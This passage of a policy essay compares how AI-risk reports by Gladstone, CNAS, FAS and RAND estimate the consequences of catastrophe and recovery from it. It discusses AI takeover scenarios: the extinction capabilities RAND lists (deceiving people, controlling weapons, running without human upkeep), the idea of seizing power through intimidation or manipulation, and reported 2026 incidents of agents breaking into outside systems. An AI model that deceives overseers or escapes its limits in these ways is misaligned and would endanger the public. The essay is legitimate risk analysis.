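Harris and colleagues expect regulators to replace the 18 months with their own figure, based partly on "the lead times required by contingency planners". The breakout timeline is therefore supposed to give the government enough time to carry out its plans, and the time needed depends on what those plans contain. Officials might suspend a company's licence within a day, but producing and distributing a new vaccine takes months, and replacing large grid transformers can take more than a year. Planners would have to decide what damage they were preparing for before choosing a lead time, so a consequence analysis would have been directly useful to Gladstone's own scheme.

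The executive summary calls for "scenario-based contingency plans" but doesn't name the scenarios. It lists these plans alongside education for officials, working groups and a framework of warning signs as ways to respond rapidly to incidents involving advanced AI. According to Mowshowitz, the full report's section on emergency powers would let the government suspend licences, order companies to take precautions, halt certain capabilities or even impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the intervention later proved unjustified.

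These powers apply to AI developers and might stop an incident from growing, especially if the dangerous system still runs in a data centre the government can reach. They would do little for a city that had already lost its water supply. Plans for regaining control of an AI system are a separate subject with a more detailed literature.

### The argument over extinction

Much of the public reaction concerned the report's warning, quoted in TIME, that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". The text of the executive summary mentions extinction only in a footnote, which defines catastrophic risks as risks of catastrophic events "up to and including" ones that would lead to human extinction, but sets no minimum severity.

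Krietzberg objected that the case depended on AGI, which did not exist, and that the authors claimed there was evidence for power-seeking AI without exploring it. The report concedes that there is no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI will behave dangerously, or that it will behave safely. Its authors relied on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems, and acknowledged that this approach had "significant limitations". The computer scientist David Bader told Krietzberg that the subject attracted a lot of hype but also involved real threats, and he approved of the plan to secure the AI supply chain.

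Mowshowitz, who shared most of Gladstone's worries, made a more telling criticism. He thought the report would not persuade an informed sceptic, because it relied on a few alarming anecdotes to show that laboratories were unprepared. Three worried employees among some 200 interviewees could be the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their own laboratory was unprepared, which Gladstone could presumably have counted.

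In an interview for GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the team had sought out sceptics as well as company leaders and concerned researchers. It had also held workshops where WMD experts from across the US government looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations. Harris conceded that "we can't be certain" but said that a growing body of data suggested possible "WMD-scale effects". In the companion survey, Harris and colleagues respond to the common charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to obtain regulation that suits them. They point out that many of the researchers raising the alarm have no financial stake in regulation, and that a government convinced of the danger might nationalise the companies.

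The authors said less about what an AI catastrophe would do to people than about whether the danger is real. Jeremie Harris told TIME that one of the worst cases would be a catastrophe that "completely shuts down AI research for everybody", so that nobody receives the technology's benefits. Edouard Harris said that if a model turns out to be dangerous after its developer has published it for anyone to download, "all you can do is just take the damage". The WMD experts at the workshops would have known how governments estimate the damage from other weapons, but the executive summary does not apply those methods to AI.

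### Past disasters in two CNAS reports

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to move the discussion away from extinction. In its *Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well a state can respond. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe causes large-scale losses of life or economic vitality and requires a response from the highest levels of the state, which at first cannot manage its effects or mismanage them. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

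This definition has an advantage over a fixed death toll because it takes into account the government's ability to cope. It also explains two of the authors' less obvious claims. They think that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China, partly because its government has mismanaged crises and censored news of accidents. They also argue that AI could make any catastrophe worse by filling the public's sources of information with falsehoods when people need to know what to do. The drawback is that classifying an event requires estimating both how much harm it does and how well officials perform, so the same outbreak could be a disaster in one country and a catastrophe in another.

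CNAS takes past incidents in finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear command and control as hints that AI might speed up the production of biological weapons, start a financial meltdown through automated trading, or cause an accidental exchange of weapons. The report's main framework sorts the sources of danger into four groups: new capabilities, technical failures, integration into complex systems, and the conditions in which companies develop AI. Complex systems can have "tight coupling", which means that their parts depend on each other so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

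Drexel and Withers chose this framework because they found it hard to predict the likeliest AI catastrophes and their impacts, which would depend on how people used AI. That justifies caution about forecasts, but past disasters have measurable aftermaths. A financial crisis, for example, leaves years of data on unemployment and lost output. An analyst who uses one as a precedent for how an AI failure might begin could also use it to make a first rough estimate of the range of damage. In their summary and introduction, Drexel and Withers use the precedents only to show what could go wrong. They do recommend that the US government plan for AI catastrophes abroad and strengthen the country's resilience to them.

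In 2024 CNAS thought that current AI did not yet significantly change existing catastrophic risks in any one field. Its next report on the subject, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, has a more urgent tone. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) note that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes, while GPT-5, two and a half years later, could complete ones that take more than two hours. They want the federal government to build three capacities: awareness of new risks, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response.

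Egan and colleagues also recommend contingency planning for "AI risk scenarios", but they list it under quick policy changes and say its purpose is "expedited policy action". Such a plan would have a draft rule or executive order ready when needed. Under incident response, they propose updating the government's cybersecurity playbooks with help from AI companies, holding regular tabletop exercises (discussions in which officials and companies rehearse a crisis) and reviewing each incident afterwards. These measures would help contain an incident and are more practical than much of Gladstone's plan. The recommendations do not specify the scale of incident that responders should expect.

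In the introduction, Egan and colleagues say that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. They fear, much as Jeremie Harris did, that an AI disaster would likewise cause a public backlash and damage American AI development. That would be an economic consequence, but Chernobyl also led to a mass evacuation and decades of research on contaminated land and long-term illness. An emergency planner would learn more from these than from the fate of the nuclear industry.

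### A chapter on consequences

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, gives consequences a chapter of their own. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants and uses a formula common in national security:

$$\text{risk}=\text{threat}\times\text{vulnerability}\times\text{consequence}$$

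Threat covers who might cause harm and with what capabilities, and vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed. FAS puts no values into the formula, so it serves as a checklist. It fits loss of control poorly, as the report recognises. If bad training or weak oversight turns an AI system into an adversary, the vulnerability has created the threat, so an analyst can no longer estimate the two separately and multiply them.

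FAS proposes three dimensions for assessing consequences: the magnitude of the harm, how long it lasts, and its "systemic depth", meaning how far it reaches into political, economic and social life and how hard it is to repair. Duration and depth come close to addressing the aftermath and recovery. FAS applies the three dimensions to its worst cases qualitatively. With units such as deaths, months without power and years to rebuild, they would make a workable template for a consequence analysis.

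| Field | Harm in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Biology | A pandemic that outpaces detection and response, with long economic and political disruption |
| Nuclear and radiological | A "dirty bomb" with perhaps few immediate casualties, but panic and lasting economic damage |
| Cyber | Coordinated attacks on power, finance, transport or health care, with failures that spread between them |
| Information | A gradual loss of trust in elections, institutions and news |
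| Loss of control | Anything from a rapid escape by a very capable system to a slow surrender of human influence |

An emergency planner could start with some of these cases. Based on the radiological one, for example, a planner might prepare more for panic and a long clean-up than for mass casualties. But none of the cases gives the number of people affected, a duration or a point at which recovery would be complete.

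Much of the chapter is about how a war might start. FAS explains that opaque AI systems could lead officials to mistake a malfunction for an attack, that faster systems leave leaders less time to check, that a cyber operation could provoke a military response, and that a strike cannot be undone once the error is discovered. Its historical example is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a false warning of incoming missiles. These are consequences of an AI error, but they are still part of the pathway to harm for the people a strike would hit, and the analysis stops roughly where the 1979 attack cases begin.

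The chapter's only damage figures come from past events. FAS compares a rapid loss of control to two self-replicating things that spread beyond anyone's control: the NotPetya malware of 2017, which cost more than $10 billion, and COVID-19, which cost more than $10 trillion. The analogy is sensible, and the pandemic at least offers detailed records of deaths, overloaded hospitals and economic recovery that an analyst could adapt, but FAS cites only the financial costs. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and FAS adds that a rogue AI could do vastly more harm than either event, so the comparison provides neither a best estimate nor an upper limit.

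## The US government's 2024 assessment of six global catastrophes

RAND had less freedom than Gladstone and the think tanks to decide how much to write about consequences in its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, because the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 called for estimates of both the likelihood and the consequences of each threat. DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requested the study, and DHS published it at the end of October 2024, according to Pielke. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

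The assessment's six chapters, one for each hazard, share a core structure, which makes it the closest thing available to a controlled comparison between AI and older dangers. The comparison is imperfect because different members of the 19-person team worked on each hazard and could depart from the structure where they saw a need. But the sponsor, the law and the framework were the same for all six, so a gap that appears only in the AI chapter needs an explanation specific to AI.

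### A common framework

RAND assessed four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, societal instability (economic losses and failures of government) and "reduced human capability", which includes health, bodily safety and control over one's surroundings. It rated deaths within a few years of the event on a four-step scale, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". It rated the other three by intensity, geographic extent and duration, which ranged from months to centuries. RAND looked beyond deaths because an event that kills comparatively few people could still bring society to a halt.

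These categories fit the last four of the six questions fairly well. Societal instability covers damage to infrastructure and government, reduced capability covers much of what survivors would face, and duration touches on recovery. A chart in the framework traces the path from a hazard to its direct effects and then to recovery or permanent loss. RAND had high confidence that extinction would be permanent and that people could recover from lesser events. It had medium confidence in its understanding of how societies recover from catastrophes, for which history offers some evidence, and low confidence about recovery from a collapse of civilization.

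The team focused on describing the process and consequences of each hazard, an approach that some researchers call a "storyline", rather than on estimating probabilities. It argued that the evidence for probabilities was too thin for many of the hazards, and that ranking them by probability would hide more than it showed, since an asteroid strike and a nuclear war come about in such different ways. This choice should have favoured consequence analysis, because analysts can describe what a catastrophe would do without first agreeing on how likely it is.

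For each hazard, the team then looked for four types of countermeasure: making the event less likely, disrupting the mechanism that leads to harm, reducing the severity of the effects, and improving response and recovery. Its example was a solar storm that threatens electricity grids. People could rely less on electricity, or engineers could shield equipment and shut it down when a warning comes. They could also keep spare high-voltage transformers and build small local grids to limit the damage. If these measures failed, stocks of food and a well-funded recovery operation would keep people alive until the power returned.

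### The nuclear chapter and the AI chapter

The nuclear chapter has subsections on mortality, societal instability, ecosystem instability and reduced human capabilities. Its death estimates rely on Cold War damage models, which often showed hundreds of millions of prompt deaths from an all-out exchange and tens of millions from a more limited one. According to the chapter, many of the injured would die for lack of medical care, even after attacks meant to spare civilians.

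A nuclear war might destroy a larger share of a country's industry than of its population. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon analyst Alain Enthoven calculated that a retaliatory strike of 400 megatons would kill 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 per cent of Soviet industry. RAND adds that surviving factories could be nearly useless without transport and other key links. Some analysts have predicted a return to preindustrial conditions, but RAND considers such social effects hard to predict and says they may not depend much on how many weapons explode.

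The assessment treats extinction inconsistently. A summary table lists human extinction as a possible result of ecological damage from a nuclear war, but according to the chapter on nuclear war, this is unlikely with existing or foreseeable arsenals. The chapter's conclusion is better supported. In its example, 50 small weapons hit each city of at least 10 million people. Even on worst-case assumptions, less than 165 million tonnes of soot rise high enough to affect the climate for long, compared with 750 million to 2.5 billion tonnes after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

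In the AI chapter, RAND argues that AI, unlike the other five hazards, "has no inherent kinetic or physical effect", and compares it to petrol poured on a fire. Malicious people could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI systems in important roles could fail or pursue the wrong goals. The chapter explains these mechanisms in some detail, citing researchers who made a vehicle's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on it, and others who corrupted a model by tampering with only 0.1 per cent of its training data.

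The AI chapter's section on the resulting risks has five headings: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, disruption of social and economic systems, and human disempowerment. These are types of catastrophe that AI might cause or worsen, whereas the nuclear chapter's headings are types of harm. Under "nuclear war", for instance, a leader orders retaliation after a faulty AI system warns of incoming enemy missiles. The reader has to turn back to the nuclear chapter for what happens next.

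| Question | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Deliberate attack, miscalculation or false warning | Malicious use, or failure of AI in important systems |
| Likelihood | From negligible to over 80 per cent this century | "Deeply uncertain", with survey medians of 2 to 5 per cent |
| Deaths and injuries | Hundreds of millions killed directly, possibly billions indirectly | No estimate |
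| Infrastructure and government | Governments collapse; losses of up to hundreds of trillions of dollars | Examples such as power cuts and market losses, but no total |
| Conditions for survivors | Much lower living standards, trauma, lasting illness | Loss of control over human affairs, with no account of daily life |
| Recovery | Stocks of food and medicine, continuity of government; no timetable | "Not applicable" |

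The AI chapter says little about survivors' lives after a takeover beyond a 1970 quip by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that computers might keep people as pets. Its clearest figure for damage is the $440 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in a single day in 2012 because of an ordinary software fault. Its survey figures resemble p(doom) estimates. In 2022 the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

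The idea of AI as an amplifier partly justifies the missing death toll. In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, an AI system that makes an existing catastrophe more likely changes its probability from $p$ to $p'$ and may leave the damage $x$ much as it was. The extra expected harm is then

$$\Delta=(p'-p)\,x$$

The nuclear chapter cites an estimate by the mathematician Martin Hellman of about 1 per cent a year for large-scale nuclear war. Suppose that AI raised this to 1.1 per cent, and that such a war would kill 300 million people directly. AI would then add 300,000 expected deaths a year. The increase is invented, and an average like this hides how bad the war would be, but the calculation needs no new model of nuclear war. The RAND report contains most of the inputs but does not combine them.

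The chapter acknowledges that AI could make other catastrophes more damaging as well as more likely. For example, a pathogen designed with AI could be deadlier than a natural one, and false information could make people ignore official advice during an outbreak. An analyst could start with the death toll of an existing scenario and vary it, perhaps by assuming that fewer people accept a vaccine, but the chapter does not do this for any of its examples.

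### Why recovery is "not applicable"

The difference is plainest in the table of countermeasures. All six hazards have entries for reducing the likelihood of the event, although for supervolcanoes the entry says that no credible option exists. The last two types of countermeasure, which deal with consequences, look like this:

| Hazard | Reduce the severity of effects | Enhance response and recovery |
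|---|---|---|
| AI | Blank | Not applicable |
| Nuclear war | Shelters, evacuation, dispersal of likely targets | Stocks of food and medicine, continuity of government |
| Pandemics | Preparedness, greater trust in health institutions | Faster development of treatments and vaccines, better communication |
| Supervolcanoes | Warnings, large evacuations, untested geoengineering | Disaster recovery, evacuation, replacement resources |
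| Climate change | Technical, regulatory and behavioural measures | Expansion of existing relief and recovery |
| Asteroids and comets | Breaking up the object in space, warnings, evacuation | Coordinated planetary defence, preparations on the ground |

The AI chapter's own table has the same blank and the same "not applicable". Its other entries cover prevention and control: building trustworthy systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring systems in use, and retaining the ability to change them or return to an earlier version. Changing or reverting a system could limit the damage, but only if operators act in time.

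RAND explains that AI could lead to catastrophe by many undefined pathways, which makes a review of how society might recover "impractical, if not infeasible". It adds that even if a highly capable system escaped human control, it would be unclear how a catastrophe would follow. RAND asks what actions such a system would have to take to count as a global catastrophic risk, and what their consequences would be, but leaves both questions open and describes the existing answers as thought exercises.

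This is a reasonable objection to vague accounts of takeover, because a planner can't decide what to stockpile for a scenario that ends with an AI system doing something unspecified. But takeover is only one of the chapter's five headings, and the others include outcomes that the same report describes well. People would need the food and medical supplies in the nuclear column if an AI error started a nuclear war, and the vaccines in the pandemic column if someone used AI to make a pathogen.

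The electricity grid is the clearest case. The AI chapter describes an attack in which criminals or a hostile state send customers fake discount offers so that they use more power when demand is already highest. According to the chapter, attacks on AI systems in the grid could cause widespread outages and affect hospitals. RAND had recommended spare transformers, local grids, food stocks and recovery money for the solar storm. Some of these measures wouldn't help against particular attacks, as a spare transformer can't stop false messages, but food and backup power would help after either a solar storm or an attack.

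The report's final chapter also casts doubt on the "not applicable" entry. It says that resilience, government capacity and civil defence would help with many, possibly all, of the six risks. It recommends scenario planning, games and exercises for the hazards with the weakest evidence, including AI. The team may have meant only that it knew of no recovery measure specific to AI, but then the entry should have referred planners to the other five columns.

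### Estimates from thin evidence

RAND says that there is little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. The supervolcano chapter suggests that this lack alone does not explain the empty cells.

A supereruption throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and none has occurred in recorded history. The most recent known one, at Taupō in New Zealand, was about 26,500 years ago. Research is sparse: a search of the main scientific database that the team used returned 16 papers on the risks of supervolcanoes, compared with 114 on nuclear war and 108 on pandemics. Estimates of how often supereruptions happen range from once in 14,300 years to once in 714,000. The team settled on roughly one in 15,000 years, or a yearly probability of

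$$\frac{1}{15{,}000}\approx 6.7\times10^{-5}$$

The chapter nevertheless estimates a short-term death toll of tens of thousands to tens of millions, depending mainly on where the volcano is. Flows of hot gas and rock would kill nearly everyone within about 100 kilometres, and roofs would collapse under ash further away. Sulphur in the upper atmosphere would then cool the planet for up to three years and damage harvests, which could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

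The team gave the second range only low confidence. It found little peer-reviewed support and noted that some of the available numbers came from rules of thumb or a scientist's remark on a news website. This is a very weak basis for an estimate of billions of deaths, but the team discloses this next to the number, so readers can discount the estimate and researchers can see which part needs work.

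The chapter works out some intermediate effects, such as crop losses, better than the number of deaths. An eruption in the central United States might destroy 95 per cent of the country's maize and soybean production. The United States grows 32 per cent of the world's maize and 28 per cent of its soybeans, so the world would lose about 30 per cent of its maize and 27 per cent of its soybeans, possibly for several seasons. A government could use these figures to plan food reserves even if it did not trust the estimate of deaths.

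Engineered pandemics are an even closer comparison to AI, because they also depend on human intentions and new technology. RAND found little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen, and it groups intentional pandemics with AI among the risks that call for special planning methods. It still lists countermeasures for the aftermath, since responding to an outbreak requires vaccines, treatments and public cooperation whether the pathogen came from an animal or a laboratory.

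Past pandemics also give analysts a starting point for assessing an engineered disease, although it might not resemble them. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 million people or more, and the Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population. AI as a whole has no such precedent, although several of the catastrophes it might cause do.

RAND was also able to assess hazards with a wide range of outcomes. Asteroids can do anything from breaking windows to causing a mass extinction, so RAND divided them by size. An object about 30 metres across, which arrives about once a century, could devastate a city, one of 300 metres a country, and one of 3,000 metres the world. The asteroid chapter gives expected deaths by size and maps the infrastructure that a hypothetical small asteroid would hit in a medium-sized American city.

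An analyst could similarly divide AI catastrophes into cases such as a month-long regional blackout, a pandemic from an engineered virus, and a nuclear exchange after a false alarm. These cases would not cover every possibility, and nobody could estimate their frequency the way astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but each would have a specific kind of damage to estimate.

Uncertainty about likelihood can't explain the gap, because the nuclear chapter estimates deaths from a global nuclear war even though, according to the assessment, nobody has a credible probability distribution for one. The assessment defines "deep uncertainty" as conditions in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. It applies the term to AI partly because the catastrophes AI might amplify, including nuclear war, are themselves deeply uncertain.

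The other five hazards cause known forms of damage. Volcanoes produce ash and sulphur, and pathogens make people ill, so analysts can start from there and estimate the consequences even with poor data. The team treated AI as a single hazard with no particular form of damage. That justifies leaving a blank for a takeover whose methods and results nobody has specified, but not for the blackouts, pandemics and wars in the same chapter.

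### The 30-year judgement

RAND found no "compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, or by about 2054, and considered the likelihood over a century unknowable. The first finding is not evidence that AI won't disempower humanity in that period. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden new abilities of language models are a "mirage", neither of which is a forecast of AI over three decades.

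The judgement also dates from an early stage of the technology. The team searched its databases on 11 September 2023 for papers from the previous decade, and added some later material, such as that autumn's US executive order on AI. The AI chapter covers systems ranging from face recognition and trading software to chatbots, including one that gave a lawyer made-up legal cases. The team had little evidence about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on real computer systems by themselves.

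In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected exercises meant to be simulated to the internet. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These incidents are direct evidence of AI agents exceeding their limits, though they were nowhere near a takeover. RAND's team could not have considered them in 2023.

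They mainly concern the first two of the six questions, pathway and likelihood. An updated assessment would include more about how an AI system might escape its test environment. It would still need an analysis of what happens to people if such a system damages a hospital network or a power grid.

### The strategy and exercise in the 2022 Act

Besides the assessment, the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which federal agencies use to coordinate their work in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for the "health, safety, and general welfare of the civilian population" after a catastrophic incident. This requirement is much closer to the Cold War work on survival and recovery than anything in the assessment's AI chapter.

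*Senate Report 117-254*, which explains an earlier version of the bill, describes in more detail the strategy legislators wanted. The strategy would provide for people's basic needs, coordinate relief with local governments, companies and charities, and arrange for allied countries to send supplies. It would also encourage households and communities to prepare so that they would not depend on government help.

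FEMA would then test the strategy. By October 2022 the bill, as printed in the Congressional Record (2022), had a section on "validation of the strategy through an exercise", and the final Act told DHS and FEMA to lead one as part of the national exercise programme. FEMA already ran a national exercise every two years, ending with a full-scale rehearsal for thousands of participants from federal, state and local agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2024).

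When the assessment came out, RAND described it as the foundation for these other duties. It is unclear whether DHS and FEMA have since completed either the strategy or the exercise. The assessment offers little help on AI to planners who have to write about the welfare of civilians, because the AI entries in the table meant to help them include a blank and a "not applicable".

According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, a summary of the Act, the strategy has to allow for an emergency that exceeds what the normal disaster-relief laws can handle, and for armed forces that are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. Planners could also start from these conditions and calculate how long a city's food and fuel would last, whether the cause was a nuclear war, a supereruption or an AI system that had disabled the grid.

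## RAND's 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone

In its 2024 assessment, RAND left open what an AI system outside human control would have to do to count as a global catastrophic risk. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a RAND study by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines the most extreme version of that question, whether AI could kill every human being. Lathrop and Moon also worked on the 2024 assessment.

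The RAND team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would ever try. Cold War analysts made a similar choice when they assumed that the attack had already been ordered. This choice brings the study closer to consequence analysis than most published work on AI, because judging whether an attempt at extinction would succeed requires estimating how many people would survive.

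### The hypothesis and the three scenarios

Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's starting hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. The team then looked for a counterexample in three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. The climate change in the third scenario is deliberate, and the team calls it malicious geoengineering.

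| Scenario | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Too few warheads to reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible route to extinction |
| Pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves | Undetermined, but possible |
| Geoengineering | Hiding a huge manufacturing effort and its effects | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

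The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study at length and gives its three routes to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in the decision to launch, an AI system might deceive leaders with propaganda about an adversary or false technical data, or it might gain control of weapons without permission. The team judged that even an AI system able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. Like the 2024 assessment, the study found that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn.

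RAND was less confident about disease and could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infected and that AI could help spread them quickly. But some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means.

The study rules out ordinary global warming as an extinction threat, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

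The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it would stand even if the pathogen scenario were entirely possible, as long as nobody had shown that it would work. Three scenarios also can't cover everything that a very capable adversary might try. In Scientific American, Vermeer concludes more carefully that extinction would be very hard to bring about but is "not completely out of the realm of possibility", and that it could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. Vermeer gives no probability. The team doubted that probability forecasts, which often put AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, were much use to policymakers.

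### Counting the survivors

The article's main calculation concerns a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people. If $N$ is the population and $\ell$ the share of infected people who die, and if the disease reaches everyone, the number of survivors is

$$S=N(1-\ell)=8{,}000{,}000{,}000\times 0.0001=800{,}000$$

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If that means 4,000, something else would have to kill 99.5 per cent of the survivors to reduce them to that minimum.

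A disease that reaches everyone is itself a strong assumption. If it reaches only a share $e$ of the population, the number of survivors becomes

$$S=N(1-e\,\ell)$$

If 1 per cent of people avoided infection on islands, in remote valleys or behind closed borders, about 81 million people would survive, a hundred times as many as if everyone were infected. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, 80 million would remain. Isolated communities are therefore a much bigger obstacle to extinction than the few people who might survive infection.

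The figure of a few thousand is less secure. An essay on *the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before allowing for damaged infrastructure or a changed climate, partly because groups might avoid each other for fear of infection until each was too small to sustain itself. This is only its author's best guess. If it is right, Vermeer's minimum population would probably die out, although 800,000 people would be well above that range. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Vermeer says only that a few thousand people could revive the species, while the essay considers how likely they would be to do so.

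Where the survivors live also matters. If the 800,000 were spread in proportion to today's population, a city of a million would have 100 people left and a town of 10,000 would have one. Most would have to travel to find a group large enough to run a farm, let alone a hospital. If the same number lived on a few islands that the disease never reached, they would still have their families, officials and doctors.

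The study recognises that a count of survivors taken just after the disaster could be misleading. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, it says that extinction could be a high risk even with a viable population, because the survivors would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". It adds that a capable adversary might combine several methods. Three successive attacks that each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive would reduce 8 billion people to 80 million, then 800,000, then 8,000. But this assumes that the survivors of one attack are as easy to reach as everyone else was. People who survived the first attack because they lived far from any city would probably be harder to kill in the second.

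So the separate verdicts in the table may understate the danger from a combined attack, but multiplying the death rates would overstate it. An analyst would need to know whether the same people survive each method.

### What the extinction test discards

Vermeer is open about how strict the test was: "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us." In Kaplan and Garrick's notation, the damage $x$ can then take only two values:

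$$x=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if too few people survive to continue the species}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On this scale, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people scores zero, the same as a false alarm that an officer catches in time. The pathogen in Vermeer's example kills 7,999,200,000 people, almost four times the threshold of 2 billion deaths that Pielke quotes for a mass-mortality event. This still counts as a negative result, and the article has no further description of the world the pathogen leaves behind.

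Describing the world survivors would live in is useful even to someone interested only in extinction, because their conditions affect whether they die out. After a fast pandemic, they would have far more stored food, housing and fuel than they could use, and might have years to learn how to farm, but perhaps nobody nearby could operate a power station or perform surgery. After a nuclear war and a nuclear winter, the same number of survivors might have ruined warehouses and no harvest, and would need food within weeks.

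A first estimate of recovery is also possible from the numbers in the article. If a population grows at a steady yearly rate $g$ from $S$ survivors, it returns to its original size $N$ after

$$t=\frac{\ln(N/S)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, a little faster than it grows now, 800,000 people would take about 925 years to become 8 billion again, and 4,000 people would take about 1,460 years. These figures are optimistic, because populations grew far more slowly for most of history, and they leave out the recovery of industry and government. They still help to show that "revive the species" can describe a process lasting many centuries.

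The study comes closest to the question of damaged infrastructure when it considers what would happen to the AI. Once a pandemic had killed enough people, the study argues, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down, so the AI might not be able to kill everyone who remained. But this shutdown would also be one of the main conditions survivors faced, because the power failure that stops a data centre also stops water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment, and millions of people might still be alive when it happened.

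A count of survivors also leaves out how quickly a catastrophe unfolds. Missiles arrive within minutes, whereas an AI system in the geoengineering scenario would have to make and stockpile gases over a long period and then wait for the planet to heat up. In the study, the system therefore has to hide both its actions and their effects. A secret factory might go unnoticed for years, but a temperature rise large enough to threaten everyone seems harder to hide, since people all over the world measure temperature independently. However, the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so discovering the plot late might not be enough to stop the warming. To judge how useful a warning would be, an analyst would have to estimate the time between the first detectable warming and the first widespread crop failures, and what governments could do in that time.

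Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. These are sensible measures against many dangers besides AI. Vermeer presents the first three as ways to increase humanity's chances of survival, but they mostly prevent a catastrophe or detect it early. None of them includes food reserves, shelters or plans for isolated communities, even though isolated communities save the species in the pathogen scenario.

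### Four capabilities

According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI system had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as those used to launch missiles or manufacture chemicals.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plans in time.
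4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The list gives readers something to check as the technology changes. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He noted that developers were already working on more autonomous systems and had seen AI capable of scheming and deception. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during security tests, are relevant to the second item, though breaking into a company's network falls far short of controlling a missile force.

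*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down opposing opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, and its optimistic side includes an argument very similar to the fourth item. In that version, superintelligence arrives before AI systems can sustain themselves physically, so a system that caused civilization to collapse would stop running while some people survived. The argument depends on that order, because robots able to run power stations and repair data centres could keep the system running.

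A lesser catastrophe requires far less than all four capabilities. A faulty warning system could start a war by convincing a president that missiles are on the way, even if nobody intended extinction and the AI stopped working once the war ended. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen supplies the intention and the physical work. The absence of one capability is therefore reassuring about extinction, but it is little evidence about whether AI could contribute to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

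### Would an AI in control need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, thinks the study was wrong to focus on whether a single attack would kill everyone. It argues that those who seize power usually do so by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, rather than by killing everyone they want to rule. In its example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI system might need even less force if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time.

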